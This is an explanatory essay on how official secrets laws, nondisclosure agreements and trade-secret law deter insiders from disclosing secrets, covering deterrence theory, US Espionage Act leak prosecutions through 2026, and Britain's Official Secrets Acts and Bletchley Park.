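# Legal Deterrents to Disclosure: Official Secrets Laws, Nondisclosure Agreements and Trade-Secret Law

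## What counts as a secret in law, and how punishment is meant to deter disclosure

Legal deterrents to disclosure are the statutes, contracts and lawsuits that states and companies use to threaten insiders who pass on secret information. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the secret, such as a civil servant, soldier, contractor or company engineer. Disclosure means passing secret information to anyone not authorised to have it, whatever the motive, and a leak is a disclosure to the press or the public. The main instruments are the US Espionage Act, Britain's Official Secrets Acts, nondisclosure agreements (NDAs, contracts to keep specified information confidential), trade-secret lawsuits, and the US Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime.

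Most insiders would keep most secrets even without official secrets laws, nondisclosure agreements or trade-secret law, because they want to keep their jobs, do not want to let colleagues down, and often agree that the information should stay secret. The importance of each legal instrument therefore depends on how much it adds to these reasons, and for whom.

### Recipients and duties

An engineer at a company that trains AI models might have an internal report on how the company built its latest model and which safety tests the model failed. She could pass the report to a foreign state, take it to a competitor in exchange for a better job, give it to a journalist, send it to a regulator or a legislative committee, or wait ten years and put the story in a memoir.

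Her chance of being found out varies, even though she discloses the same document each time. A foreign state or a competitor gains most if nobody else learns of the disclosure, so both have reason to help her hide it. The company learns at once from a newspaper story that someone has talked, though not who, while a memoir published under her name identifies her. A regulator may keep both the report and her name confidential, and there is more reason for the law to permit this disclosure than any of the other four.

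The law defines secrets in several ways. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret under its own rules. The Espionage Act protects national defense information, which overlaps with classified information but doesn't depend on the marking. A company's information may be secret because a contract lists it, or because it is a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner guards. The duty to keep these secrets has three sources.

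| Source of the duty | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal statute | Anyone the statute describes, whether or not they agreed to anything | A public prosecutor | Prison or a fine |
| Contract, such as an NDA | The people who signed it | The employer or agency on the other side | Damages, or loss of money that the contract promised |
| Property-like right in information | Anyone who takes, uses or discloses it wrongfully, including a rival that signed nothing | A court, when the owner sues | An order to stop, and damages |

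One act can breach all three duties. In practice, they differ in who decides whether to enforce them. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and has other crimes to pursue. An employer can sue without anyone's permission, and may not need to sue if the contract lets it withhold money.

### The arithmetic of a threat

The standard account of how such threats work comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice between costs and benefits. In the simple version that Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out, a person compares three outcomes: the value of not offending, U(N); the value of offending and escaping, U(E); and the value of offending and suffering punishment, U(P). If p is the probability of punishment, the person offends when

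p × U(P) + (1 − p) × U(E) > U(N).

Rearranging the terms shows when the threat succeeds:

p × [U(E) − U(P)] > U(E) − U(N).

The bracket on the left is the cost of the sanction, and the right-hand side is what the offender gains by getting away with it. Punishment requires that someone first find the offender, so p is itself a product of two probabilities. For secrets, then, the threat deters a disclosure when

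p(detection) × p(sanction given detection) × cost of sanction > expected benefit.

Suppose a statute carries ten years in prison, and the engineer would give up $3 million to avoid serving them. Suppose also that investigators trace one disclosure in ten, and that one traced disclosure in ten leads to that sentence. The expected cost to the engineer is 0.1 × 0.1 × $3 million, or $30,000. The expected prison time is 1% of ten years, or about five weeks.

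Suppose instead that she would forfeit $200,000 of vested equity, meaning company shares she has already earned. She plans to speak under her own name, so detection is 95% likely, and the company cancels the shares in 95% of such cases. The expected cost is 0.95 × 0.95 × $200,000, or $180,500. This penalty is one fifteenth the size of the first, but its expected cost is six times as large. If disclosure is worth $100,000 to her, the threat of losing her shares will deter her even though the ten-year sentence would not.

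In the formula, doubling the severity of the sanction deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of detection, so there is no reason yet to favour certainty over severity. Becker himself leaned towards severity. A 1% chance of ten years in prison and a 10% chance of one year both come to an expected sentence of about five weeks, but a risk-averse person will dread the first more, and catching fewer offenders saves money on policing. On that reasoning, a severe secrecy statute that prosecutors seldom use would be good policy.

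### What criminology has found

The evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is weaker than the evidence that policing does. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a criminologist's review, found that increasing police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review of the economics literature, also found that crime responds to police and to the availability of decent jobs, with far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

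Nagin's chapter *Deterrence*, published after the 2013 review with the same main title, singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people one conviction further from that penalty. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall measurably at 18, when the harsher adult courts take over. Young men in a national survey put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they were legally adults, but their reported behaviour did not convincingly change. The mildest threat worked best. It was the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail, which got people to pay overdue fines in a randomised trial.

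Nagin interprets these results to mean that the first months of a sentence deter, while extra years on top of a long one add little or nothing. The research therefore suggests that raising a secrecy statute's maximum sentence from ten years to twenty would add very little deterrence. It does not show that the statute could drop its prison terms without losing deterrence.

The chapter also narrows the usual claim about certainty, because almost all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, the first factor in the formula. The policing studies do not show whether taking a harder line on people already caught deters anyone. The risk of being caught may itself deter people because friends, employers and neighbours react to an arrest whatever a court later decides. This seems to apply especially to insiders. Someone whom investigators identify as a source can expect to lose a job, and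 perhaps a career, before any prosecutor considers the case.

Deterrence depends on what people believe about punishment, and their beliefs can be far off. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (Apel, 2022) reports that people know the punishments set by law only imperfectly but do notice changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them personally. *Arrested Development*, a criminology article, however, lists several earlier studies that looked for a link between actual and perceived risk and found none. Both could be true if people learn from cases close to them rather than from national rates. Staff at an agency, for example, will hear about the colleague who went to prison but are less likely to know how many others were never traced.

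*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a paper for a US defence project, cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. It also cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk hardly affects behaviour when its likelihood is below about 30%. If a similar threshold applies to disclosure, the 1% chance of prison in the example above has almost no deterrent effect, and even a tenfold improvement in detection would raise it only to 10%, still well below the threshold.

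### Where ordinary crime is a poor guide

Burglars and car thieves are numerous, and many offend repeatedly in places that police can watch, whereas an insider may disclose a secret only once, while sitting at a desk. An episode in Nagin's chapter hints that this difference matters. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Copying a file resembles fraud more than robbery. A company's closest equivalent to a police patrol is probably software that records who opens and downloads which files.

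Research on employees is more relevant to disclosure than research on street crime. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies, with 10,547 observations, of whether staff follow their employers' information-security rules. Compliance had a correlation of 0.33 with the perceived certainty of formal sanctions and 0.29 with their perceived severity. The margins of error overlap, so certainty has almost no lead over severity at work, although it has a clear lead in street crime. The correlation between severity and compliance was stronger where the conduct was at least partly malicious (0.40) than where it was not (0.24).

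These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. Only one study in the malicious group examined clearly malicious conduct, and much of the other research concerns things like idle web browsing. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, shows that nearly all relied on employees' self-reports. Just two used archival records of behaviour, and both concerned personal internet use at work. Employees who tell a researcher they would obey a rule might still accept a rival's money for secrets.

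Motive is the larger obstacle to deterrence. The formula best fits an insider who sells secrets to a competitor, because the benefit is cash and can be compared with a fine or a prison term. Tyler also finds that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes. Even then, the offer may exceed the expected penalty.

A foreign intelligence service can change every part of an insider's calculation about whether to disclose. It can teach methods that lower the chance of detection, pay more than any rival company would, and promise refuge that makes punishment unlikely even after detection. It can also threaten the insider's family, and to deter disclosure, fear of legal punishment must then outweigh fear for the family.

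The deterrence model fits people who act from conscience worst. Some plan to give their names, which makes detection almost certain, and some regard punishment as proof of good faith. Tyler's review of research on political violence, an extreme case of acting on conviction, concludes that calculations of cost and benefit seldom drive such violence and that perceived injustice matters more. One of the 53 employee studies, a survey on internet rules by Li and colleagues, found a milder version of this result. Severe sanctions raised the intention to comply only among staff with very weak personal norms against breaking the rules, and lowered it among staff with moderate or strong norms.

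A threat of punishment can therefore backfire with people who were keeping the secret out of loyalty. Economists call this crowding out. The penalty leads people to treat an obligation as a choice with a known consequence, and some then decide to accept the consequence. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) lists 13 mechanisms through which punishment may affect offending, eight of which increase it, though the evidence for many of them is mixed. A heavier penalty for disclosure is therefore not guaranteed to reduce it, quite apart from the question of which disclosures ought to happen.

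### Theft deterred and warnings chilled

Some secrets ought to be disclosed. If an engineer sends a report to a regulator, the law may protect her and the public may benefit. Yet she has the same employer and contract, and much the same fear, as she would if the disclosure were unlawful. Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect in US constitutional law as a government action indirectly deterring a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights to free speech. A broader definition is more useful for companies, because employers can frighten people too. In this broader sense, a chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear a sanction.

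The formula shows how a threat too weak to deter theft can still discourage warnings. Suppose the engineer's report to the regulator is lawful and she signs it, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will cancel her $200,000 of shares anyway and get away with it. Her expected loss is 0.95 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $38,000. A loss of that size would not deter a colleague with a $100,000 offer from a rival. The engineer has no such offer, so unless the law pays rewards for such reports, her conscience is her only reason to accept the loss, and it would not be surprising if she kept quiet.

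Vague rules make this worse, because the 20% in that calculation is her guess about how a law or contract applies to her, and a cautious person guesses high. Fear of punishment may also not be the only reason people stay silent. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) proposes a theory of social conformity, in which people who are unsure of their position do what those around them do, whereas conventional theories rest on fear of legal harm or lost privacy. If Penney is right, a company's staff could stay silent even after it stopped enforcing its NDAs.

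Either effect is hard to measure because many disclosures never come to light. Five prosecutions a year could mean that there were 50 disclosures and one in ten led to court, or that there were 500 and one in a hundred did. A fall in prosecutions could mean that the threat is working or that investigators are missing more disclosures. Durlauf and Nagin describe a related problem in early research on crime. Those studies measured the certainty of punishment by dividing prison admissions by recorded crimes, then compared the result with the crime rate, which rests on the same count. Errors in that count alone could make it look as if punishment deterred crime. Street crime has victims who call the police, but the owner of a copied file still has the file and may never learn that a foreign state or a competitor has it too.

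The cases that deterrence prevents are even harder to count. Nagin points out that arrests per reported crime measure the risk only for offences that were committed, and leave out the opportunities that people passed up because the risk looked too high. With secrets, those opportunities include both the sale that an engineer decided against and the safety warning that she never sent, and the company's records show neither.

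## The US Espionage Act and leaks of classified information

No single US law criminalizes all unauthorized disclosures of classified information. Prosecutors rely on several statutes, and in leak cases they most often use the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917 as the country entered the First World War. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains how the Act's provisions differ in whom they cover and what a prosecutor must prove. The five provisions most relevant to leaks and spying are all in Title 18 of the US Code, which contains most federal crimes.

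### What a prosecutor must prove

| Provision | Whom it covers | Information | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 793(d) | Anyone who lawfully holds the material and passes it to someone not entitled to it | National defense information | Willful | 10 years |
| 793(e) | Anyone who holds it without authorisation and passes it on | National defense information | Willful | 10 years |
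| 793(f) | A lawful holder who lets it be lost, stolen or removed, or fails to report the loss | National defense information | Gross negligence, for letting it go | 10 years |
| 794 | Anyone who passes it to a foreign government, party or military force | National defense information | Intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
| 798 | Anyone who discloses it, to the harm of the US | Classified information on codes and communications intelligence | Knowing and willful | 10 years |

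Sections 793(d) and (e) make it easier to prosecute an insider for handing over a document or photograph than for describing the same secret over the phone. In both cases, the prosecutor must show that she acted willfully, which generally means that she knew the act was unlawful. If she only described the secret, the prosecutor must also show that she had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

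Charges for carelessness are rare. Mulligan and Elsea found only one charge under the Act's gross-negligence clause between 2000 and 2023, against an FBI agent whom investigators suspected of supplying secrets to a Chinese national over 20 years. He pleaded guilty to making false statements instead.

The Act does not define national defense information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase broadly to cover the armed forces and related defense preparations. It held that the Act was not too vague to enforce, because prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind. Later courts added that the government must have closely guarded the information and that its release could harm the United States or help a foreign power, though prosecutors need not prove actual harm.

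A classification marking comes close to settling both points. Judges seldom second-guess the executive on national security. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who gave journalists the name of a covert colleague, a judge held that courts can largely infer from classification that a trained employee had reason to believe disclosure could do harm. An insider with a security clearance therefore has little room to argue that the secret was harmless.

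### Why sources and spies face the same law

Sections 793(d) and (e) forbid passing material to anyone not entitled to receive it, which includes newspaper reporters as well as foreign agents. Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, challenged this reading in the 1980s after he gave classified satellite photographs of a Soviet naval vessel to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. He argued that Congress had meant the Act only for spies. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected his argument in 1988. It reasoned that section 794 already covered classic spying and that the two sections differed in who received the secret.

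Morison also said he wanted the public to see how serious the Soviet threat was and to support a bigger defence budget. Prosecutors said he wanted cash and a job at the magazine. The court held that a good motive did not cancel the intent to hand over photographs he knew to be classified, and that the First Amendment did not protect him. One judge who agreed with the result warned that the government must still prove potential damage in each case, or the Act would become a general secrets law that Congress had refused to pass.

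A public-interest defence came closest to acceptance in the case of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists charged in 2005 with receiving secrets from a Pentagon analyst and passing them on. The trial judge ruled that for information, as opposed to documents, the government had to prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government, which someone who sincerely meant to help the country would lack. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, reportedly because of this ruling and because a trial would have exposed classified information. The judges in the later leak cases against Kiriakou and Thomas Drake, a senior National Security Agency (NSA) official, declined to follow the ruling and held that a defendant can have reason to believe a disclosure could cause harm without wanting to cause it. Mulligan and Elsea report that no court has acquitted a leaker on the ground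 that the public interest justified the disclosure.

There is a practical case for the courts' refusal to allow a public-interest defence. If it were available, any of the millions of people who hold security clearances could release a secret and argue about its value afterwards, and the government might have to reveal further secrets to answer them. But the refusal means that a jury hears little about why the defendant acted, and that someone who exposes an unlawful programme faces the same ten-year maximum under section 793 as someone who sells photographs to a magazine. In any event, the defence would matter only to the few leakers who reach court.

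The Act's wording also covers people who receive secrets and publish them, but the government has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for doing so. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, though several justices suggested that the government might be able to prosecute them afterwards. The main case against a publisher was that of Julian Assange, who ran the website WikiLeaks. Prosecutors accused him of soliciting and publishing files from Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst. In 2024 he pleaded guilty to one conspiracy charge under the Act in a deal that sentenced him to time already served.

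### From crime report to guilty plea

A leak case normally starts with a published story. The agency whose secret appears in it sends the Justice Department a crime report, called a referral. The department replies with 11 questions, including whether the story is true and whether the agency could declassify the material for a prosecution. Government lawyers then decide whether to open an investigation. If the FBI finds a suspect, prosecutors decide whether to charge that person. Most defendants plead guilty.

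No source follows one group of leaks through every stage, but several partial counts give a fair idea of how many drop out between stages. The FBI told the Senate Judiciary Committee how many investigations it had opened and suspects it had identified from 2005 to 2009. For 2009 to 2015, Government Executive's *Criminal Referrals for Leaks of Sensitive Government Information Have Surged* reports an average of 39 referrals a year, or about 273 in all, using figures that the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, obtained. The best source for the first Trump administration is *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which won the underlying records in a lawsuit. It gives 120 referrals in 2017, 88 in 2018, 71 in 2019 and 55 in the first nine months of 2020, or 334 in all.

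| Stage | Period | Number | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 2005–2009 | 26, against 183 referrals | 14% |
| Suspects identified | 2005–2009 | 14, against 183 referrals | 8% |
| People charged | 2009–2015 | 8, against about 273 referrals | 3% |
| People convicted | 2009–2015 charges | 7, against about 273 referrals | 3% |
| People charged | 2017–September 2020 | 5, against 334 referrals | 1.5% |

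The eight people charged from 2009 to 2015 are those Mulligan and Elsea describe as leaking to the press or WikiLeaks. Five pleaded guilty, a jury convicted one, and a court-martial convicted Manning. The eighth, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who revealed the agency's mass collection of data, fled to Russia. The five people charged in the later period are four whose prosecutions POGO tentatively matches to referrals, plus Joshua Schulte, a CIA engineer who gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks.

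The two periods together had 13 charges and about 607 referrals, a rate of about 2%. Neither list of defendants is complete, and adding people charged only with related offences, such as lying to investigators, would raise the figure somewhat. Cases also take years, so some of these charges came from referrals made before the period began, and some referrals may have led to charges after it ended.

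The chance that a given leaker faces charges differs from the 2% figure. Agencies sometimes file several referrals for one leak, as the NSA did when it sent three after a *Newsweek* article on a cyberattack against Iran, and one person may be behind many stories. Both make the risk per leaker higher than 2%. But agencies never refer some leaks, because they handle them internally or don't want to draw attention to them, and this lowers the risk.

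If the 2% figure is roughly right, a source who anticipated a five-year sentence if convicted would face an expected prison term of about five weeks. A 2% chance is also far below Paternoster's suggested threshold of about 30%. People may still have to pay large legal fees even if prosecutors never charge them. In 2013 the Justice Department said it would work with intelligence agencies to handle more leaks through administrative sanctions, such as withdrawing security clearances, rather than prosecution.

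The jump in referrals in 2017 is poor evidence that leaks had multiplied. The CIA made 75 of that year's 120 referrals. In the previous ten years, it had made 93% of its referrals in the year it opened a file on the leak, but in 2017 the share fell to 41%, which suggests the agency was going back over old cases. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, told POGO that more of the referrals were too weak to justify opening an investigation. The lower charging rate after 2017 may therefore reflect weak referrals as much as any failure to catch leakers.

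Leak investigations increased. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said in November 2017 that 27 were open, compared with nine opened in the last three years of the Obama administration.

### Where cases fail

Investigators fail to identify a suspect in most leaks because too many people knew the secret. In 2015, *USA Today* described a secret surveillance programme at the Drug Enforcement Administration after speaking to more than a dozen current and former officials. The agency sent a referral, but no indictment had followed by 2021. People outside an agency may also know its secrets. A former CIA official told POGO that colleagues believed many leaks of CIA material came from the House Intelligence Committee, which receives the material for oversight.

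Even when the government identifies a leaker, it may not prosecute, because a trial can do more damage than the leak. A prosecution confirms that the story was true, and the defendant may need secret documents for their defense. During the Second World War, officials considered prosecuting the *Chicago Tribune* for a story implying that the US Navy had read Japanese codes. Japan did not change its codes, and the War Department asked prosecutors to drop the matter to avoid alerting the Japanese.

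The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 makes it harder for defendants to escape trial by threatening to reveal secrets. A defendant must tell the court before trial which classified material she expects to use. The judge decides what is relevant, and the government can offer a summary or an edited version in place of the original. If the judge finds the substitute unfair to the defence and the government still refuses to release the original, the judge can dismiss the affected charges.

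In 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts, five of them under the Espionage Act, over information about mismanagement at the NSA that reached the *Baltimore Sun*. Much of the material was unclassified or already public, and the judge ruled that the government's proposed substitutes for classified evidence would not let Drake present his case properly. He pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation. The judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable".

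Another explanation, which the law professor David Pozen gave in *The Leaky Leviathan* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2013), is that officials don't want to punish most leaks. He distinguished leaks that defy the leadership from "plants", which senior officials arrange or approve, and described a large grey area between them. Officials use plants to test a policy, send a message abroad or put their side of a story without taking responsibility for it. A plant is only useful if readers can't be sure it is one. If the government prosecuted every real leak, readers would know that any unpunished story had official approval, and plants would lose their credibility. On this account, the government tolerates many genuine leaks because they make plants harder to identify.

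The treatment of senior officials gives this some support. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, shared classified information with his biographer and lover, and received probation and a $100,000 fine for a misdemeanour. General James Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI during an investigation into stories about a cyberattack on Iran, and President Obama pardoned him before sentencing. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, supporting a pardon for Morison in 1998, warned that prosecuting leakers evenhandedly could put a whole administration at risk. Agencies can also quietly protect their friends. Pozen points out that the Justice Department often consults the referring agency about whether to investigate, which in effect gives that agency's leaders a veto.

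One objection is that governments may have tolerated leaks because they could not stop them. The political theorist Rahul Sagar replied to Pozen in *Creaky Leviathan*, a title that suggests weakness rather than design. An undated commentary by the Federation of American Scientists offers evidence for that view, attributing the rise in prosecutions under Obama partly to email and phone records that made sources easier to identify. If tolerance had been settled policy, better ways to identify sources should not have changed the number of cases so quickly. The commentary also describes repeated pressure from the congressional intelligence committees for more prosecutions.

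The two accounts probably apply to different people. Better tools made it easier to catch contractors and junior analysts, who make up most of the defendants and had no one to approve their disclosures. Weak detection is a less convincing explanation for the small number of cases against senior officials, because investigators did identify Petraeus and Cartwright. Pozen's explanation seems better for officials at that level.

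### What leakers receive

| Person | What they disclosed | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Loring Morison | Satellite photographs, to a magazine | Trial, 1985 | 2 years; pardoned in 2001 |
| Chelsea Manning | More than 250,000 diplomatic cables and other files, to WikiLeaks | Court-martial, 2013, after partial guilty plea | 35 years; commuted after about 7 |
| Reality Winner | One report on Russian election hacking, to a news site | Guilty plea, one count, 2018 | 63 months |
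| Daniel Hale | Documents on US drone strikes, to a reporter | Guilty plea, one count, 2021 | 45 months |
| Jack Teixeira | Large numbers of files, many about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group | Guilty plea, six counts, 2024 | 15 years |

The number of counts explains much of the gap in sentences. Each count under section 793 carries at most ten years, so a defendant who pleads guilty to a single count cannot receive more than that, while Teixeira, with six counts, could. The volume of material also matters. Harold Martin, a contractor who hoarded more than 50 terabytes of secret data over 20 years, agreed to a nine-year term, well above Winner's, although he was not convicted of giving any of it to anyone. Manning's 35-year sentence reflected both the size of the disclosure and a military court's conviction on nearly every charge.

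Hale gave away far more documents than Winner but served a shorter sentence, so volume can't explain the difference. Winner's plea agreement fixed her term at 63 months, while Hale's judge had discretion and imposed much less than prosecutors wanted. Motive is no defence at trial but can affect sentencing, though its influence looks modest. Winner said that the public was being lied to, yet she received more time than Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who got 13 months for telling a Fox News reporter about North Korea's nuclear plans.

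Except in cases of very large disclosures, people imprisoned for leaking to the press generally received sentences of about one to five years. Raising the ten-year maximum would make no difference in such cases, because judges rarely impose sentences near it. Manning's prosecution did not stop Snowden, whose first disclosures appeared in June 2013, while Manning was on trial and facing a possible life sentence. Snowden had already left the country, which reduced his chance of punishment.

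### Reporters' records and the cases of 2026

Investigators who cannot identify a source from an agency's own files can sometimes do so from a reporter's records. In 2012 someone told the Associated Press about a foiled bomb plot, and investigators reportedly could not name a suspect until they obtained calling records for 20 of the AP's phone lines. The records led them to Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI bomb technician, who was sentenced to 43 months in prison for the leak. Reporters have little protection in court against demands for information about their sources. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit ruled that neither the First Amendment nor federal common law lets journalists refuse to testify about their sources. The ruling matters because the CIA, the Pentagon and the NSA all have their headquarters in that circuit.

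The main limits have come from the Justice Department's own rules, which each administration can rewrite. After an outcry over the AP records, the department promised in 2013 that, in all but exceptional cases, it would notify news organisations before seeking their records. In 2021 it stopped using subpoenas and other compulsory orders against journalists engaged in newsgathering, with a few exceptions, and it made this a formal regulation in 2022. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that protection in April 2025. Under the new rules, prosecutors can again use subpoenas, court orders and search warrants to identify a reporter's sources if senior officials approve.

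By November 2026 the second Trump administration had issued 19 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets, most of them in leak investigations, according to *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves* (Gosztola, 2026), a critical account by a journalist who covers government secrecy. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor. He was already in custody, so the search could strengthen the case against him but could not have led agents to him. Its larger effect may be on Natanson's other sources, who had reason to fear that the government would now read their messages.

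Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister (2026), in *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*, report that prosecutors stopped trying to make the reporters testify about their sources for stories on the president's new aircraft, after admitting legal errors. In a separate investigation, probably into a story about a botched Navy operation in North Korea, the Fourth Circuit told the government to narrow its request for journalists' LinkedIn data. The five journalists had published nearly 1,000 articles in the period the request covered, and fewer than 5% appeared to concern the subject of the leak.

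Matthew Cole, who co-wrote the North Korea story, has had less success. The government subpoenaed his testimony and more than two years of his notes, and secretly obtained his phone records. In July, a magistrate judge recommended that the court reject his challenge. If the district judge agrees, Cole may have to choose between naming his sources and facing fines or jail, the Freedom of the Press Foundation warned in *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources* the day before a November hearing.

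The case of Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor whom the FBI arrested in October 2026, suggests that investigators can often trace a leak without a reporter's help. Prosecutors allege that he passed secrets to a journalist he was dating, who published them in an online newsletter. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* describes how the FBI says it identified him. At most six people had opened the newsletter's page from the government facility between March and October. Investigators say only Brinksman had both read all five articles and opened the five classified reports that matched them. Phone records, building logs and emails added to the evidence. A judge released him before trial over the government's objection, and he has not been convicted.

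An agency that logs every search can run such a comparison within days, so the chance of detection has probably risen for staff who look up documents outside their own work. It has probably risen less for officials who learn a secret in a meeting and repeat it in conversation, since dozens of colleagues may have heard it too and no log records who talked. Reporters' phone records could help identify some of these officials if investigators can get them.

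Prosecutors brought Espionage Act charges in at least four leak cases in 2026, compared with little more than one a year between 2009 and 2015. Besides Perez-Lugones and Brinksman, they charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, in April, and James Comey, a former FBI director, in October. No referral figures for these years are public, so it is impossible to say whether a larger share of leaks now leads to charges.

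Comey's case in particular provides little evidence about detection. It concerns a disclosure that someone else allegedly made to the *New York Times* on October 5, 2016. Prosecutors filed the charges exactly ten years later, without going through a grand jury. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* reports that his lawyers call the case untimely and say two earlier investigations, in 2017 and 2019, found no grounds for charges. If they are right about those investigations, what changed between 2019 and 2026 was the government's willingness to prosecute.

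## Britain's Official Secrets Acts, from Bletchley Park to the National Security Act 2023

For most of the twentieth century, Britain had the kind of general secrets law that the US Congress refused to pass. Parliament rushed through the *Official Secrets Act 1911* during a scare about German spies. Section 1, on spying, covered anyone who, for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State", approached a military site, or collected or shared information that might be useful to an enemy. From 1920 each count carried up to 14 years in prison. In 1961 a judge sentenced George Blake, an intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, to three consecutive maximum terms, a total of 42 years.

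Section 2 of the *Official Secrets Act 1911* made it a crime for an official to disclose, without authority, any information learned on the job, even if the disclosure did no harm and involved no spy or enemy. A clerk who told a neighbour what the ministry spent on coal was technically committing a crime. The section also covered government contractors and people who received information with good reason to believe the disclosure was illegal. The maximum sentence was two years. The section exempted officials whose duty "in the interest of the State" was to pass the information on, an exception that became important in 1985.

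British officials often speak of having "signed the Official Secrets Act", but signing does not affect whether the Act applies to them. The signature is meant to make sure they know about it.

### What kept Bletchley Park quiet

Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, was the wartime base of the codebreakers who read messages that German forces had encrypted on Enigma and other machines. The resulting intelligence was known as Ultra. *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000), a magazine article in British Heritage, puts the staff at 12,000. In *Policing the Past* (2004), the historian Richard Aldrich describes a wider group of tens of thousands of people who worked on Ultra and on wartime deception. Very few of them spoke publicly about this work for almost 30 years.

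According to the history blog *Security at Bletchley Park* (siginthistorian, 2022), new staff read and signed an extract from the Act and signed again when they left. Managers warned them never to mention the work outside. From 1942 the security officer, Henry Hayward, also lectured each group of recruits. He explained the Act, how careless talk could lose Britain its source, and how to answer questions from friends and parents without sounding mysterious. The recruits then signed a declaration that repeated his main points. Messengers, cooks and maintenance workers heard a shorter version that did not explain what the organisation did.

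Hayward relied little on punishment. He wanted people who had talked to feel that he was "helping a weaker vessel" rather than scolding a child. Some staff talked, especially at dances on American air bases, and occasional checks of the post always turned up a few careless letters. None of the breaches he found was serious.

The Act alone does not explain the later silence, because it also bound people who did not keep quiet. Former members of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied Europe, faced the same two-year maximum sentence as the codebreakers but began publishing memoirs in 1945. Their work had been harder to hide, since it involved explosions for which foreign resistance groups wanted credit. Officials tried much harder to protect codebreaking, which they expected to use against future enemies.

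Loyalty better explains why many of the staff kept silent. They had joined during a war for national survival and had promised both their colleagues and the state that they would say nothing. In 1978, four years after a bestseller had told the story, the foreign secretary told Parliament that people who had kept their promises were asking where they stood now that the government had released some Ultra records (Hansard, 1978). Their questions suggest that they still felt obliged to keep silent, although people who feared prosecution might have asked too.

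Most of them also had little to tell. Bletchley gave people only the information they needed and discouraged sections from discussing their work with one another. A machine operator might have known her task well without knowing which messages it helped to break or what commanders did with them.

There was also little audience for disclosures about Ultra. In 1945 intelligence chiefs decided to give the public a detailed history of the war with Ultra left out. Aldrich describes how official historians learned the secret so that they could hide it, and how officials vetted the memoirs of generals and ministers. A 1968 book on naval intelligence appeared with asterisks in place of the references to Ultra that its author had to delete. A Polish book described the breaking of Enigma in 1967, but hardly anyone noticed. A veteran who talked in the 1960s would have had to persuade listeners to doubt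 the histories they had read.

The Act probably mattered most to people with a manuscript to publish. Unlike someone who only talked, they could not hide, and section 2 could be used against the publisher too. In 1969 MI5, the domestic security service, worried that an official history would weaken the moral and legal restraint on former agents who wanted to write. John Masterman, who had helped run Britain's double agents, published his account in the United States in 1972 after officials tried to stop him.

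Bletchley's staff kept quiet in public, but John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union. He risked a much heavier penalty than a memoir writer did, but Britain never prosecuted him.

### Winterbotham and Welchman

Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer who had organised the delivery of Ultra to commanders, ended the silence with *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Winterbotham broke an oath of lifelong secrecy he had himself administered to recruits. The government did not prosecute him. According to *Ultra revelations*, a chapter on the history of computing, it had somewhat relaxed its ban on mentioning Ultra that spring and had been planning for some years to release wartime records.

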